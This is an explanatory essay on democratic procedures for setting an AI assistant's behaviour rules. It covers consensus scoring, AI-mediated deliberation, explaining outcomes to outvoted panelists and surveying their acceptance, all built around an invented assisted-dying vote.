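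The score only ranks statements, so someone still has to choose a cut-off. The 2023 exercise used 0.723, which two groups reach if about 85% of each agrees. Neither X nor Y comes close. The Computational Democracy Project points out that a small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it, even if everyone else is in favor. This protects minorities from new rules, but it may also leave the questions people care about most unanswered. The assistant still has to say something when a user asks about assisted dying, and if the panel has dropped the question, company staff or the training data will determine the response.

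The score also ignores how large the groups are. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 approve. If approval is 60% in both groups, the score is 0.36. If all 30 people in the smaller group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, the score rises to 0.43, although most of the larger group is now on the losing side. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest agreement rate in any group instead of the product, so the even split scores higher. The drawback, according to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), is that the group that agrees least alone determines the result, whatever its size.

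Both scores protect only the groups that the organizer or the software has identified. Suppose that Polis finds two groups of 100 people, each with 10 disabled members. If all 20 disabled participants oppose a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the score is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, which would have passed easily in 2023. To reduce this problem, Blair and colleagues split participants in many ways instead of one. To score a statement, they divide participants by whether they approve of each of the other statements in turn, measure how well the statement being scored bridges each divide, and average the results. A statement then scores well if its supporters disagree about many other things. But this would help the disabled participants only if some of those other statements also separated them from the other participants.

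We lack evidence that losers accept consensus rules more readily. Blair and colleagues tested their measures on French election data and a Polis debate about Seattle's minimum wage. These tests show how the rankings change, but not how the losers felt about them.

### A veto in proportion to a group's size

A decision rule can also protect a minority from the results it dislikes most without letting it block everything. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from the 1980s called the proportional veto core. Under it, a group of 38% of voters can block a text if its members all prefer the same alternatives to that text and those make up more than 62% of all alternatives. A larger group needs to agree on a smaller share of the alternatives.

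Letting people strike out drafts can produce such a result. Suppose the organizer prepares 101 drafts of the assisted-dying rule for the 100 panelists. In random order, each panelist removes the draft they like least among those that remain, and the one left at the end becomes the rule. The 38 opponents can remove 38 drafts between them, so they can get rid of the ones they find intolerable but can't prevent a rule they merely dislike.

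This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the drafts. If 90 of the 101 are strongly permissive, opponents who strike out 38 will still end up with a strongly permissive rule. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They tested the idea only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so nobody knows whether real losers would value the veto.

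### Statements written by an AI mediator

Instead of choosing between fixed proposals, a group can ask a mediator to write one that most members can support. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like this:

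1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner. The system repeats this to produce four finalists.
4. The participants rank the finalists themselves.
5. Each person privately criticizes the winning statement, and the system uses these critiques to draft revised statements in the same way.
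6. The participants rank the revisions, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The system used Chinchilla, a language model now long out of date, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what a current model could do. In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were trained amateurs who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants also chose the revised statement over the original in roughly two-thirds of cases.

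The researchers placed each opinion and each group statement on a scale between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. That weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statement, probably because the first draft appealed to the majority and so drew more criticism from the minority.

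However, participants' own views moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Groups became less divided overall, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. If the minority was persuaded, the process left fewer losers. Some people may instead have given in, although writing in private should have reduced the pressure to conform. When a representative sample of 200 people from the UK used the system, their views on Brexit did not move, so an organizer shouldn't expect mediation to end a disagreement about assisted dying.

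The minority's influence also holds only on average. The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which always elects a statement that beats every other one head-to-head, even by a slim majority. Chooi and colleagues imagine 99 neutral drafts that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half of the voters prefer the insulting draft, it wins. The developers can change the voting rule. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that doing so could give minorities more weight, and mention an earlier system that could consider only the most dissatisfied participant.

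None of this measured losers' consent, because the groups did not have to live under the statements they endorsed. A statement can also win support by being vague. Both sides of the panel could endorse "The assistant should discuss the end of life honestly and with care" while expecting different answers from the assistant. Whoever trained the model would then choose between those answers, and one side would lose without a vote. Vagueness isn't inevitable, since outside raters judged the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators. An organizer can check whether a statement hides a disagreement by asking people from both sides what the assistant should say to several specific questions under the new rule, then comparing their answers.

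*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. A company that used an AI mediator to write rules for its own model might therefore miss many of the people most likely to object to those rules. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, because participants otherwise have to keep reading, writing and coming back. This would save them time, but they could lose an argument without seeing it.

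### Letting each user choose

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about AI could use different systems. A company can offer a version of this within a single product by fixing some limits for everyone, such as a ban on encouraging suicide, and letting each user decide whether the assistant discusses assisted dying within those limits. The panel would then vote only on the limits and the default setting. Losing the vote on the default would be a mild loss, provided that users know about the setting and can easily change it.

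Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why a loss is milder when the losers have an alternative. They imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. If the user can easily buy it in person or through another assistant, nobody has coerced them, just as a vegan supermarket does not coerce its customers. But if everyone has to shop through that one assistant, whoever wrote its rules has restricted what the user can do. On this view, outvoted people have a weaker complaint when several differently aligned systems are available. The argument is philosophical, and the paper offers no data on whether having an alternative satisfies them.

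User choice does little for the panelists who voted no because they feared for someone else, since they can't change that person's settings. Economists call harms to other people negative externalities, and Bachmann and colleagues warn that people often disregard them or treat them as somebody else's problem. If a company makes a harmful behavior optional, it may please nearly all its users while leaving the victims with no say.

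The organizer should therefore ask whom a setting affects before handing it to users. The tone or length of an answer mostly affects the person reading it, so there is little reason to make anyone lose a vote over it. How the assistant handles assisted dying also affects other people, so the panel would still have to decide how much to leave to the user. It might allow general information for any adult who asks, but require the assistant to change course when a user seems to be at risk. Some panelists would lose that vote too, but they might lose less than in a vote on the whole subject.

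Conitzer and colleagues add that using separate systems can divide people unnecessarily. They also note that it is not always possible, since a government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict when they interact.

### Who chooses the rule?

The 38 would have favored a two-thirds threshold and the 62 would have opposed it, so the panel could have argued about the decision rule as fiercely as about assisted dying. Steingrüber and Baum raise this problem as an objection to democratic approaches in general. Supporters of these approaches argue that when nobody can prove which values are right, letting the affected people decide justifies the result. But every procedure itself rests on values, such as equal votes, that some of those people may reasonably reject. Software that looks for consensus also rests on such values. *Computing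 Consensus* (2026), a critical study of Polis, argues that technologists who claim to save democracy also produce a particular idea of it.

Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which is too little to guide a model. Someone then has to add to it, and anyone who disagrees with the additions again has to live with a decision they didn't agree to. This objection applies mainly to consensus rules and mediated statements. A majority vote can produce a detailed rule, though it leaves a minority that never agreed to it.

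Experts in ethics could instead make the decision by weighing each moral theory by how likely they think it is to be true, then choosing the option that does best on balance. Steingrüber and Baum think this might justify a rule without a public vote, but people who disagreed with the experts would still lose, and some would ask who had chosen the experts. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgment with public input and safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable.

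An organizer can fix the decision rule before people know whom it will favor, even though no rule will be acceptable to everyone. The Brexit petitioners' demand for a 60% threshold was easy to dismiss because so many of them signed after they had lost. The organizer should publish the threshold or cut-off, the method of forming groups, and what the assistant will do if nothing passes, all before the first statement comes in.

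## Explaining the decision to the people it went against

Once the organizer announces that the assisted-dying rule has passed by 62 votes to 38, the company can't make the vote fairer, but it still has to decide who explains the result to the 38, what reasons to give them, and whether they can influence how the rule works in practice. Researchers have studied these choices much less than the procedures that lead up to a decision. The evidence so far suggests that a good explanation helps losers understand and trust a process, but does less to make them willing to comply. The effect also depends heavily on what they think of whoever gives the explanation.

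### What to do after the vote

In *Det är inte över förrän det är över*, a Swedish summary of their 2022 article, de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson describe four kinds of action an authority can take after an unpopular decision. Their examples come from school closures, and the last column applies the same ideas to the panel.

| Action | After a school closure | After the panel's vote |
|---|---|---|
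| Announcement | Tell parents directly instead of leaving it to the media | Write to panelists and disability organizations before telling the press |
| Explanation | Say what the closure should achieve, such as better access to qualified teachers | Say why the majority wanted the rule |
| Voice afterwards | Let parents help plan school transport | Let opponents help write the conversations that test the assistant |
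| Mitigation | Make sure the village still has a place to meet | Add safeguards for users at risk |

The researchers ran two survey experiments about the closure of an invented school. In the first, 2,911 people imagined that the school was in their municipality, and half of them also imagined that a friend's child went there. In the second, 3,704 people imagined that their own child went there. Everyone gave a first reaction, then read an account of the closure. The accounts differed in how the municipality had announced and explained the closure, whether parents could influence how it happened, and what had come before the decision. Participants then rated how far they accepted the process and the decision, and how much they trusted the decision-makers.

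A direct announcement, an explanation and a say in the implementation all improved these ratings. The improvement was clear among people imagining themselves as parents, although they were harder to win over overall. People also responded better when the municipality had talked to parents before deciding, but the later steps helped whether or not it had. An organizer who handled the earlier stages badly can therefore still improve how people respond by taking these later steps.

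De Fine Licht and colleagues recommend mitigation too, but in the summary they report no separate result for it and no effect sizes. It therefore isn't clear whether these steps increase acceptance by more than the small amount that a better procedure does. The researchers stress that a written story differs from a real political process, in which people may have a lot to lose.

Real voters may be less forgiving. The University of Gothenburg's *Unpopular political proposals affect electoral outcomes even if not implemented* describes a study in which the leading party lost voters both where a school closed and where the municipality withdrew the proposal to close one. Similarly, a company that dropped the assisted-dying rule after complaints might not win back the 38, and it would turn the 62 into losers.

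Letting losers influence the implementation risks weakening the decision itself. Parents who plan bus routes can't reopen the school, but people who write test conversations for a model could make it so cautious that the majority's decision had little effect. The company should say in advance what the losers can change, and include some of the 62 in the same group.

Many authorities do none of this. De Fine Licht and colleagues observe that municipal representatives often just refer to earlier reports, insist that the process is over, or wait until angry residents summon them. An AI company would be doing the equivalent if it only mentioned the decision in a list of updates.

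### Why losers may not believe the explanation

An explanation can fail because losers don't believe that the authority took their views seriously, or because they believe it but care only about the outcome. In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017) looked for both problems.

Researchers asked Swedish adults to imagine that politicians were about to make it easier for immigrants to stay in the country permanently. In one version there was no significant public debate. In another the politicians followed the debate closely, and in a third they also explained their views. The politicians then either went ahead with the proposal or dropped it. Participants had already given their own opinion and guessed what most citizens thought, so the researchers could separate liking the result from approving of majority rule.

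Listening and explaining increased acceptance more than following the majority did. This is a problem for the panel's organizer, whose most obvious explanation is that the majority favored the decision, 62 to 38. But losers were much less likely than winners to agree that the politicians had paid attention, even though the text gave everyone strong reasons to think so. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson found the same bias when they surveyed people affected by a real local controversy.

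The experiment tested the effect of being told that politicians had explained themselves, because the text didn't include the explanation itself. In an American study by Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling, which the researchers cite, people read explanations tailored to a senator's vote on a controversial issue. The explanations won the senator support from constituents who disagreed with the vote. But people may find it easier to support a politician than to accept a decision they dislike.

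A decision is probably harder to explain when the company has overruled its own panel. In a Belgian experiment with 3,102 people, van Dijk and Lefevere's *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* compared a citizens' panel with an ordinary decision by representatives. The panel tended to increase political support when the government adopted all its recommendations, and to reduce support when the government did not adopt them. This resembles the frustration effect, and a company that vetoes its panel's rule risks a similar loss of support.

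Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien, in *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making*, designed two further Belgian experiments to test whether a public justification can limit this damage. They expected that it could, but their conference abstract contains no results. Until someone has tested this, a company would do better to state its grounds for a veto before the panel meets than to rely on explaining it well afterwards.

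If the 38 stay quiet after reading the explanation, the company can't assume they accept the rule. They may only see less reason to object in public. *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice* (Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2018) found that people were least inclined to voice opposition when a process was both fair and transparent. Greater transparency about an unfair process did not make them speak up more.

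### Hearing from people on the other side

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which lets losers hear from the people behind the votes. They recruited 181 participants online in the United States to vote on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly prioritizing domestic over foreign applicants. After each vote, participants saw a result with a brief justification. The researchers had fixed the results in advance so that each one went against the participant's own vote.

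They varied whether participants had given an interview to an AI and whether they saw other people's experiences:

| | Saw others' experiences | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed by AI | 42 people | 48 people |
| Not interviewed | 44 people | 47 people |

In the interview, an AI system asked aloud about the person's life and work, and about their experience of low pay, discrimination and colleagues from abroad. A language model then used the transcripts to predict how much each interviewee would support each proposal. It correctly predicted whether they would support or oppose a proposal 82% of the time.

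After voting, participants who saw the experiences got a chart showing each interviewee's predicted support and how relevant their experience was. They had to open three profiles, one with low support, one with medium and one with high, and could play recordings of the person speaking. On average they explored four profiles and listened for six minutes. They did this before learning the result. An organizer would probably include the recordings in the announcement, which might work differently.

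The table shows how much seeing other people's experiences changed each attitude, in standard deviations. The figures for interviewees combine the main effect with the researchers' estimate of how much the interview altered it.

| Attitude | Not interviewed | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decisions | +0.77 | +0.45 |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | +0.18 |
| Willingness to comply | +0.34 | +0.11 |
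| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.09 |

Among people who had not given an interview, the gains in understanding and trust were large. The gain in willingness to comply was about half as large and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Its 90% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

Two of the questions behind that average gave different results. Participants' willingness to "abide by the specific proposal decisions" rose by 0.88 of a point, although this was not significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. When asked whether they would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with, their answers changed by only 0.14 of a point, which was indistinguishable from zero. The second question comes very close to measuring losers' consent, so the finding on compliance is fragile.

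The participants did not change their minds about the proposals, but they came to see the other side as more rational and more worthy of respect, which may help if the two sides have to take part in another vote.

#### Why the interview did not help more

Giving an interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but on its own had no clear effect on trust or compliance. Seeing other people's experiences raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed than among those who had not, a statistically significant difference (p = .04). Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when decisions went against them. Similarly, Hirschl and Hudson found that their description of a fair process did little for people who had commented on the draft constitution.

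The two groups may simply have differed in other ways, since the interviewees had come back for a second session a week later and the others were new recruits. Each of the four groups also had fewer than 50 people. Still, the 38 have given up a weekend to argue about assisted dying, which makes them more like the interviewees, so recordings from the other side may be more useful to people who only hear about the vote than to the panelists who lost it.

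#### The limits of the experiment

The proposals concerned labor policy, not AI behavior, and the results didn't affect anyone. The experiment also had no winners, so it can't show whether the tool would narrow the winner–loser gap, because winners might have gained just as much trust from it.

The comparison also favored the tool, because the other participants saw little beyond the result. Some of them asked for missing information, such as the percentages and the other side's arguments. The researchers could not separate the effect of the personal stories from the effect of seeing how opinion was distributed. If seeing the distribution accounted for most of the effect, an organizer could achieve much the same by showing people a bar chart.

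To make the fixed results believable, the researchers showed participants an unrepresentative crowd, choosing profiles whose average support matched those results. On the minimum wage, for example, supporters saw a crowd with an average predicted support of 41%, while opponents saw one with 63%. One participant said that hearing their own recording had convinced them that the profiles were genuine. They were, but the selection was still misleading. A company that did this in a real decision would be manipulating people, and the real voices would make the manipulation harder to notice. An auditor should therefore check how the company picked the recordings as well as whether they are real.

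A real crowd might be less convincing. If the panel had split 51 to 49, an accurate chart would show the losers how close they came to winning, and some would probably feel worse.

#### What the losers asked for

The researchers also interviewed some participants after the experiment. One rejected the majority's support as an explanation, saying "That's not a reason", and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Another asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Several wanted to revise a proposal or vote again.

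Personal stories did not impress everyone. One participant dismissed "sob stories" as a basis for broad policy and wanted people to address the opposing arguments. Another gave more weight to a nurse who described staff shortages than to people who talked only about what they would gain. For the assisted-dying rule, a recording of a dying man who wanted information would probably work better if he also said what he thought about the danger to people in despair.

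### When the explanation comes from an outsider

An AI company has a weaker connection with the 38 than a town council has with its residents. The 38 may use the company's product without feeling that they belong to any group it represents. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) argue in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns* that fair treatment may help only if the authority represents a group that people identify with. People who identify mainly with a smaller group may judge the authority by what it gives them. Some of the 38 probably feel much closer to a church, a profession or the disability movement than to the users of an AI assistant.

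People may also expect outsiders to be biased. Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, tested this in two experiments, each with 128 Swedish students. In the first, students imagined competing for a post with a colleague from another department, whose manager would choose between them. Some read that this manager often favored people from that department, and others read that the manager never did. In the second, students worked on a counting task, and a supervisor awarded a bonus prize to them or to a rival who supposedly shared the supervisor's way of thinking. The researchers showed the students made-up ratings of how fair earlier participants had found this supervisor.

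In both experiments, some students had a chance to say who should win and others did not. The table gives their average answers on seven-point scales.

| Attitude and reputation of the authority | No voice | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to accept, unbiased manager | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Willingness to accept, biased manager | 6.44 | 6.00 |
| Intention to protest, unbiased supervisor | 4.36 | 2.95 |
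| Intention to protest, biased supervisor | 3.83 | 3.63 |

Voice increased acceptance and reduced the wish to protest only when the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. The differences for biased authorities were small enough to be due to chance. Students also seemed to mind losing more when they expected bias, though this evidence was weaker. In the second experiment, losing raised their intention to protest against a biased supervisor from 3.36 to 4.09 (p = .08) but made no clear difference with an unbiased one.

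These experiments varied voice before the decision, so applying them to an explanation given afterwards is an extrapolation. It is plausible, because someone who thinks a company has its own reasons for wanting a rule will probably treat its stated reasons as an excuse. The suspected bias also differs, since the 38 are more likely to suspect the company of favoring its revenue than of favoring its own staff. If the rule had failed, the 62 might have suspected the company of trying to avoid lawsuits.

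Ståhl and colleagues advise authorities to provide explicit, truthful information that they are not biased. In the second experiment, this information consisted of ratings from people on both sides. A company could similarly publish how the outvoted members of earlier panels rated the organizer, along with any decisions that had cost it money. A company running its first panel has no such record, so it should expect its first explanation to be the least persuasive. A company with a bad record has to change its behavior before a better explanation will help.

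#### Decisions that affect a whole group

Identifying more strongly with a group can make people care less about fair procedure. *Realpolitik versus fair process* (Leung, Tong and Lind, 2007) reports three studies of decisions whose outcome affected a group as a whole. People's endorsement of a decision depended more on whether the outcome was good for the group than on whether the procedure was fair. The more strongly they identified with the group, the more weight they gave to the outcome and the less to the procedure.

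This seems to contradict Huo and colleagues, who expect fair treatment to matter most to people who identify with the authority's group. The stakes may explain the difference: fair treatment can show someone in a dispute with an authority that the group values them, but someone whose whole group stands to lose may think that accepting the decision would let the other members down. For example, a courteous letter about how carefully the panel deliberated may not make a disabled panelist much more willing to accept the assisted-dying rule if they see it as a danger to disabled people.

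Leung and colleagues found that fairness mattered more than the outcome to people's opinion of the authority. Ståhl and colleagues likewise found that having a voice improved students' opinion of the manager, regardless of the manager's reputation. A company should therefore expect a good explanation to improve people's opinion of the company more than their acceptance of the rule, and it shouldn't report better ratings of itself as evidence that they accept the decision.

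### A sample notice

A notice to the losers should give the vote count, the majority's reasons, the best argument on the losing side, a remedy and a date for reviewing the rule. Nobody has tested this combination, and some parts have more evidence than others.

Members of a majority rarely share a single reason, so the organizer should ask each member for a reason when they vote and report how many gave each one. Members should approve any summary an AI system writes, because one of Fulay's participants worried that the AI might "change my words". The outvoted members should write their own best argument, because losers tend to doubt that the company heard it and this gives them some evidence that it did. The company should also admit its financial interest, since readers will think of it anyway.

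The remedy should address what the losers were worried about. Those who feared for other people need a safeguard that works in those people's conversations. A rule with higher stakes may need an earlier review date.

If the ballot was secret, the company won't know who voted no, so it should send the notice to all 100 members. It should also publish the notice for people who had no vote. Everything in the example below is invented except the vote count.

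> To the members of the panel on assisted dying, and especially the 38 who voted against the rule: On November 15, 2026, the panel voted 62 to 38 that our assistant should, by default, discuss assisted dying with adults. We had told you beforehand that a simple majority would decide. We had kept the right to refuse the result on legal or safety grounds, and we have not used it. The rule takes effect on January 11, 2027. Each member wrote down one main reason for their vote. Of the 62 who voted yes, 34 said that people with a terminal illness already look for this information and that a refusal sends them to worse sources. Another 19 said that adults should be free to discuss the subject, and nine gave other reasons. We have published all 100 reasons without names. We earn money when people use the assistant, and this rule may lead them to use it more. Six members who voted no wrote: "A person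 in despair can ask a calm question about the law. The assistant can't see who else is in the room, or who would be relieved if they died. If it gets that conversation wrong, nobody can put it right." The majority did not disprove this. Members who replied to it thought that safeguards would make such cases rare, and they could be mistaken. Because of this argument, we have added a safeguard to the draft rule. If a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or of pressure from someone else, the assistant will stop discussing assisted dying and direct them to human help. Users can also turn the topic off for themselves, but we know this does not protect the people you were worried about. Four members who voted no and four who voted yes will help write the conversations we use to test the safeguard. They can change how the assistant applies the rule but can't cancel it. A new panel will vote on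 May 16, 2027, on whether to keep the rule. It will see the test results, all complaints about the rule with names removed, and any evidence you send us by April 16. If our outside reviewer finds a serious failure of the safeguard before the vote, we will suspend the rule until the panel has voted. You are free to disagree with this decision and to campaign against it. If you reply to this letter, a member of our staff will answer you within 14 days.

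## Measuring acceptance among the outvoted

To find out whether the 38 accept the assisted-dying rule, someone has to ask all of them, starting before the vote. The company can't rely on the replies to its notice, because the people who reply may be the angriest or the most polite. Researchers have tested short questions for this purpose, but mostly on decisions that people would have to obey. Nobody has to obey a rule about what an assistant may discuss, so the organizer needs to adapt the questions.

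### Start before the vote

On the timetable in the sample notice, a survey of the panel could run like this:

1. **A week before the panel meets,** ask each member which result they want, how strongly they feel about it, and how far they trust the company to run such panels.
2. **After the debate but before the vote,** ask again which result they want, because some will have changed their minds. Also ask how fair the process has been so far.
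3. **Within a week of the announcement,** ask separately about the decision, the procedure and the institution.
4. **In February 2027,** after a month with the rule in force, repeat those questions.
5. **In early May 2027,** repeat them again, before the new panel votes.

Members answer under a code number, and an outside researcher keeps the list that links codes to names. The ballot stays secret, and the company never sees how any one person answered.

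Without the first two rounds, the researcher can't be sure who lost, because people may misremember what they wanted or adjust it to fit the result. Strength of feeling matters too, since a mild opponent has less to accept. In a Swedish experiment on street begging, described in *S.I. 2 Pre-treatment measures and experimental vignette*, respondents said how important the issue was to them personally before they were told the decision. The same approach works for members of the public who had no vote, if they state a preference before they learn the result.

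Later survey rounds can help separate cause from effect. For *Democracy's Infrastructure*, Grimes (2005) studied seven communities along a disputed railway on Sweden's west coast, surveying residents in 2000 and again in 2002. With two surveys, Grimes could test whether people who thought the process fair in 2000 later became more accepting, or whether people who were already accepting came to think better of the process. Grimes concludes that fairness judgments help produce both trust in the authority and acceptance of its decisions. Residents cared more about whether the authority justified its actions than about having influence themselves. Still, two surveys can't rule out that something else, such as a change to the route, altered both judgments.

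The Swedish National Rail Administration helped pay for this research, although it was also the authority residents were judging. An AI company that pays for a survey of its own panel is in the same position. It can reassure readers by publishing the questions and planned analysis before the vote, and by committing to release the results whatever they are.

### What to ask

People can accept a decision while rejecting the procedure or the institution, so the survey needs separate questions about each. These sample items use a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely):

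| Subject | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Decision | How willing are you to accept the rule on assisted dying for now? |
| Decision | How strongly do you want the company to drop the rule before the next vote? |
| Procedure | How fair was the way the panel reached its decision? |
| Procedure | How suitable was a panel vote for settling this question? |
| Institution | How far do you trust the company to run panels like this one? |
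| Institution | How willing would you be to take part in another panel? |
| Resignation | How far do you go along with the rule only because you can't change it? |

The first and third items adapt the two that Esaiasson and colleagues used in all their experiments: "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" and "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was made?" The adapted version drops "comply" because the 38 have nothing to comply with. The other items are new, so an organizer should try them on a few dozen people before using them.

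A poorly worded item can make a scale less reliable. *AI and Collective Decisions* used three items to measure whether people felt heard. One was worded negatively, saying that participants' opinions and experiences "were not reflected in any way by the proposals". Answers to it were only weakly related to answers to the other two. The three items had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.55. An alpha of 1 would mean that answers to all the items rose and fell together, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the wording confused people.

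Fairness and acceptance also need separate questions because they can respond differently to the same change. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023), UK residents chose between AI systems for processing visas and parking permits. More human involvement tended to make a system more acceptable but had less effect on how fair people thought it was. "Acceptance" in this study meant agreeing that AI was appropriate for the service, which differs from losers' consent because nobody had been outvoted. A company that reports high "acceptance" of its AI should explain which kind it measured.

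### What a longer scale adds

*Towards a multifaceted measure of perceived legitimacy of participatory governance* (Haesevoets, Roets and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-item scale, with two items for each of three components of legitimacy. Input legitimacy concerns whether people can bring their views into a decision, throughput legitimacy how well the process runs between their input and the result, and output legitimacy whether the results serve people well. The researchers tested the scale by surveying 4,583 people from four stakeholder groups, using written descriptions of four ways of making policy.

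For the panel, an organizer could write two items of each kind:

| Component | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Input | People with my view had a fair chance to shape the rule. | The panel's members reflected the public. |
| Throughput | The organizer was open about how the panel worked. | The organizer treated both sides alike. |
| Output | Panels like this produce rules that work. | Panels like this produce rules that serve the public. |

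A single question about fairness can't show what went wrong. Suppose the losers on two panels both give an average score of 4 out of 7. On one panel, the input, throughput and output scores are 2, 5 and 5, and on the other they are 5, 5 and 2. The first organizer should look at who got to speak, and the second at whether the rules the panel produced are good. Asking two questions about each component also makes a badly worded one easier to spot.

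The scale measures what people think of a way of making decisions, so it can't replace a question about whether they accept a particular decision. Answers to its output items also need careful interpretation when respondents have just lost, because disliking one rule may affect their view of everything the panel might produce.

People may not distinguish the components sharply. Weil and Hänggli Fricker (2023), in *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy*, asked 90 people in Switzerland, mostly students, eight questions about acceptance, fairness, trust and influence. The answers were so closely related that one underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation, and they combined all eight into a single legitimacy score. A single score is reasonable for their purpose, but it would not show when a loser thinks the process was fair and still rejects the result.

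A change in procedure can affect answers to some survey items more than others, even when the items are usually correlated. The five items on willingness to comply in *AI and Collective Decisions* had an alpha of 0.93. Yet among people who had not given an interview, seeing others' experiences raised agreement that unwelcome decisions were "legitimately created" (by 0.69 points) and willingness to respect them (by 0.60), but barely changed willingness to adhere to them. This contrast is only suggestive, because none of the changes was significant after correction for multiple tests, but reporting only the average of the five items would have hidden it.

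### Comparing two procedures

A survey of one panel can show how many of its losers accept the decision, but not whether they would have liked another procedure better. To find that out, a researcher has to assign people to procedures at random. For example, a company could convene several panels on the same question and have half of them decide by simple majority and half by a two-thirds majority.

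Comparing the losers afterwards is hard because each procedure produces different losers. The 38 opponents lose under a simple majority, while the 62 supporters lose under a two-thirds threshold. If the 62 are more accepting, they may simply have cared less. The researcher can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who opposed the rule beforehand, whether or not they lost. That comparison measures the procedure's whole effect on opponents, including the effect of letting them win sometimes. To isolate its effect on people who lose, the researcher has to hold the result constant.

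Acceptance among the outvoted is easiest to measure with an imaginary decision. Weil and Hänggli Fricker had people rate five projects on which their municipality might spend 100,000 Swiss francs, such as parking spaces or quieter streets. The survey then described how the municipality had chosen a project, randomly varying who had proposed the projects, which of four decision methods was used, and whether the chosen project was the respondent's favorite or least favorite. This produced 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 possible descriptions, and each person rated three.

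A hypothetical case doesn't deceive respondents, because they know it is invented. In a real decision, telling half the panel that the rule had failed would give the researcher clean data, but it would be a lie about something the members care about. A company that has already made many small decisions can run the experiment without lying. It can ask people for their views on 20 of its existing rules, then show each person, at random, either a rule that matches their wishes or one that doesn't. The two sets of rules may differ in other ways, so where possible the researcher should compare how people who wanted a rule and people who didn't react to that same rule.

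Imaginary cases can also exaggerate the effect of procedure. In the Swiss experiment, a majority vote scored 1.40 standard deviations higher for legitimacy than a decision by the municipal executive, while getting one's favorite project added only 0.36. In the Swedish experiments on acceptance, the outcome mattered far more than the procedure. The Swiss score combined several questions, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because analyzing each question separately led to the same conclusions. More likely, the Swiss respondents noticed how the procedures differed because they read three descriptions in a row, and they lost little if the money went to parking spaces. Real losers see only one process, so it is safer to show each respondent just one.

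### Why the winner–loser gap misleads

Researchers often judge a procedure by its winner–loser gap, on the assumption that a smaller gap is better. Suppose that winners and losers rate their acceptance of a decision from 1 to 7 under two procedures:

| Invented example | Winners | Losers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Procedure B | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Switching from A to B makes the winners less happy and leaves the losers no better off. If 62% of people win each time, average acceptance falls from 5.2 to 4.8. Yet a company that made the switch could truthfully announce that it had cut the gap between winners and losers by more than a quarter.

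The gap between winners' and losers' fairness ratings can also stay the same when losers' ratings improve. *Process vs. Outcome?* tests in its appendix whether participatory processes narrowed the gap, and finds a statistically significant effect in only one experiment, the begging survey. (One column of the table repeats another's figures, so the table covers only 11 of the 12 experiments.) Losers' ratings rose in all 11, by between 0.09 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap mostly stayed the same because winners' ratings rose too.

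An average across winners and losers has a similar weakness. In the Swiss experiment, letting citizens propose the projects raised legitimacy by 0.27 standard deviations overall. The increase was 0.37 among people who got their favorite project, but there was no clear effect among those who got their least favorite. An organizer who saw only the overall figure might adopt the change to help the losers, even though it didn't measurably help them.

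Researchers should therefore first report the losers' own score under each procedure, along with the spread of their answers. An average of 4.1 could mean that nearly all of the 38 losers are lukewarm, or that 20 answered 6 and 18 answered 2. In the second case, almost half of the losers reject the decision.

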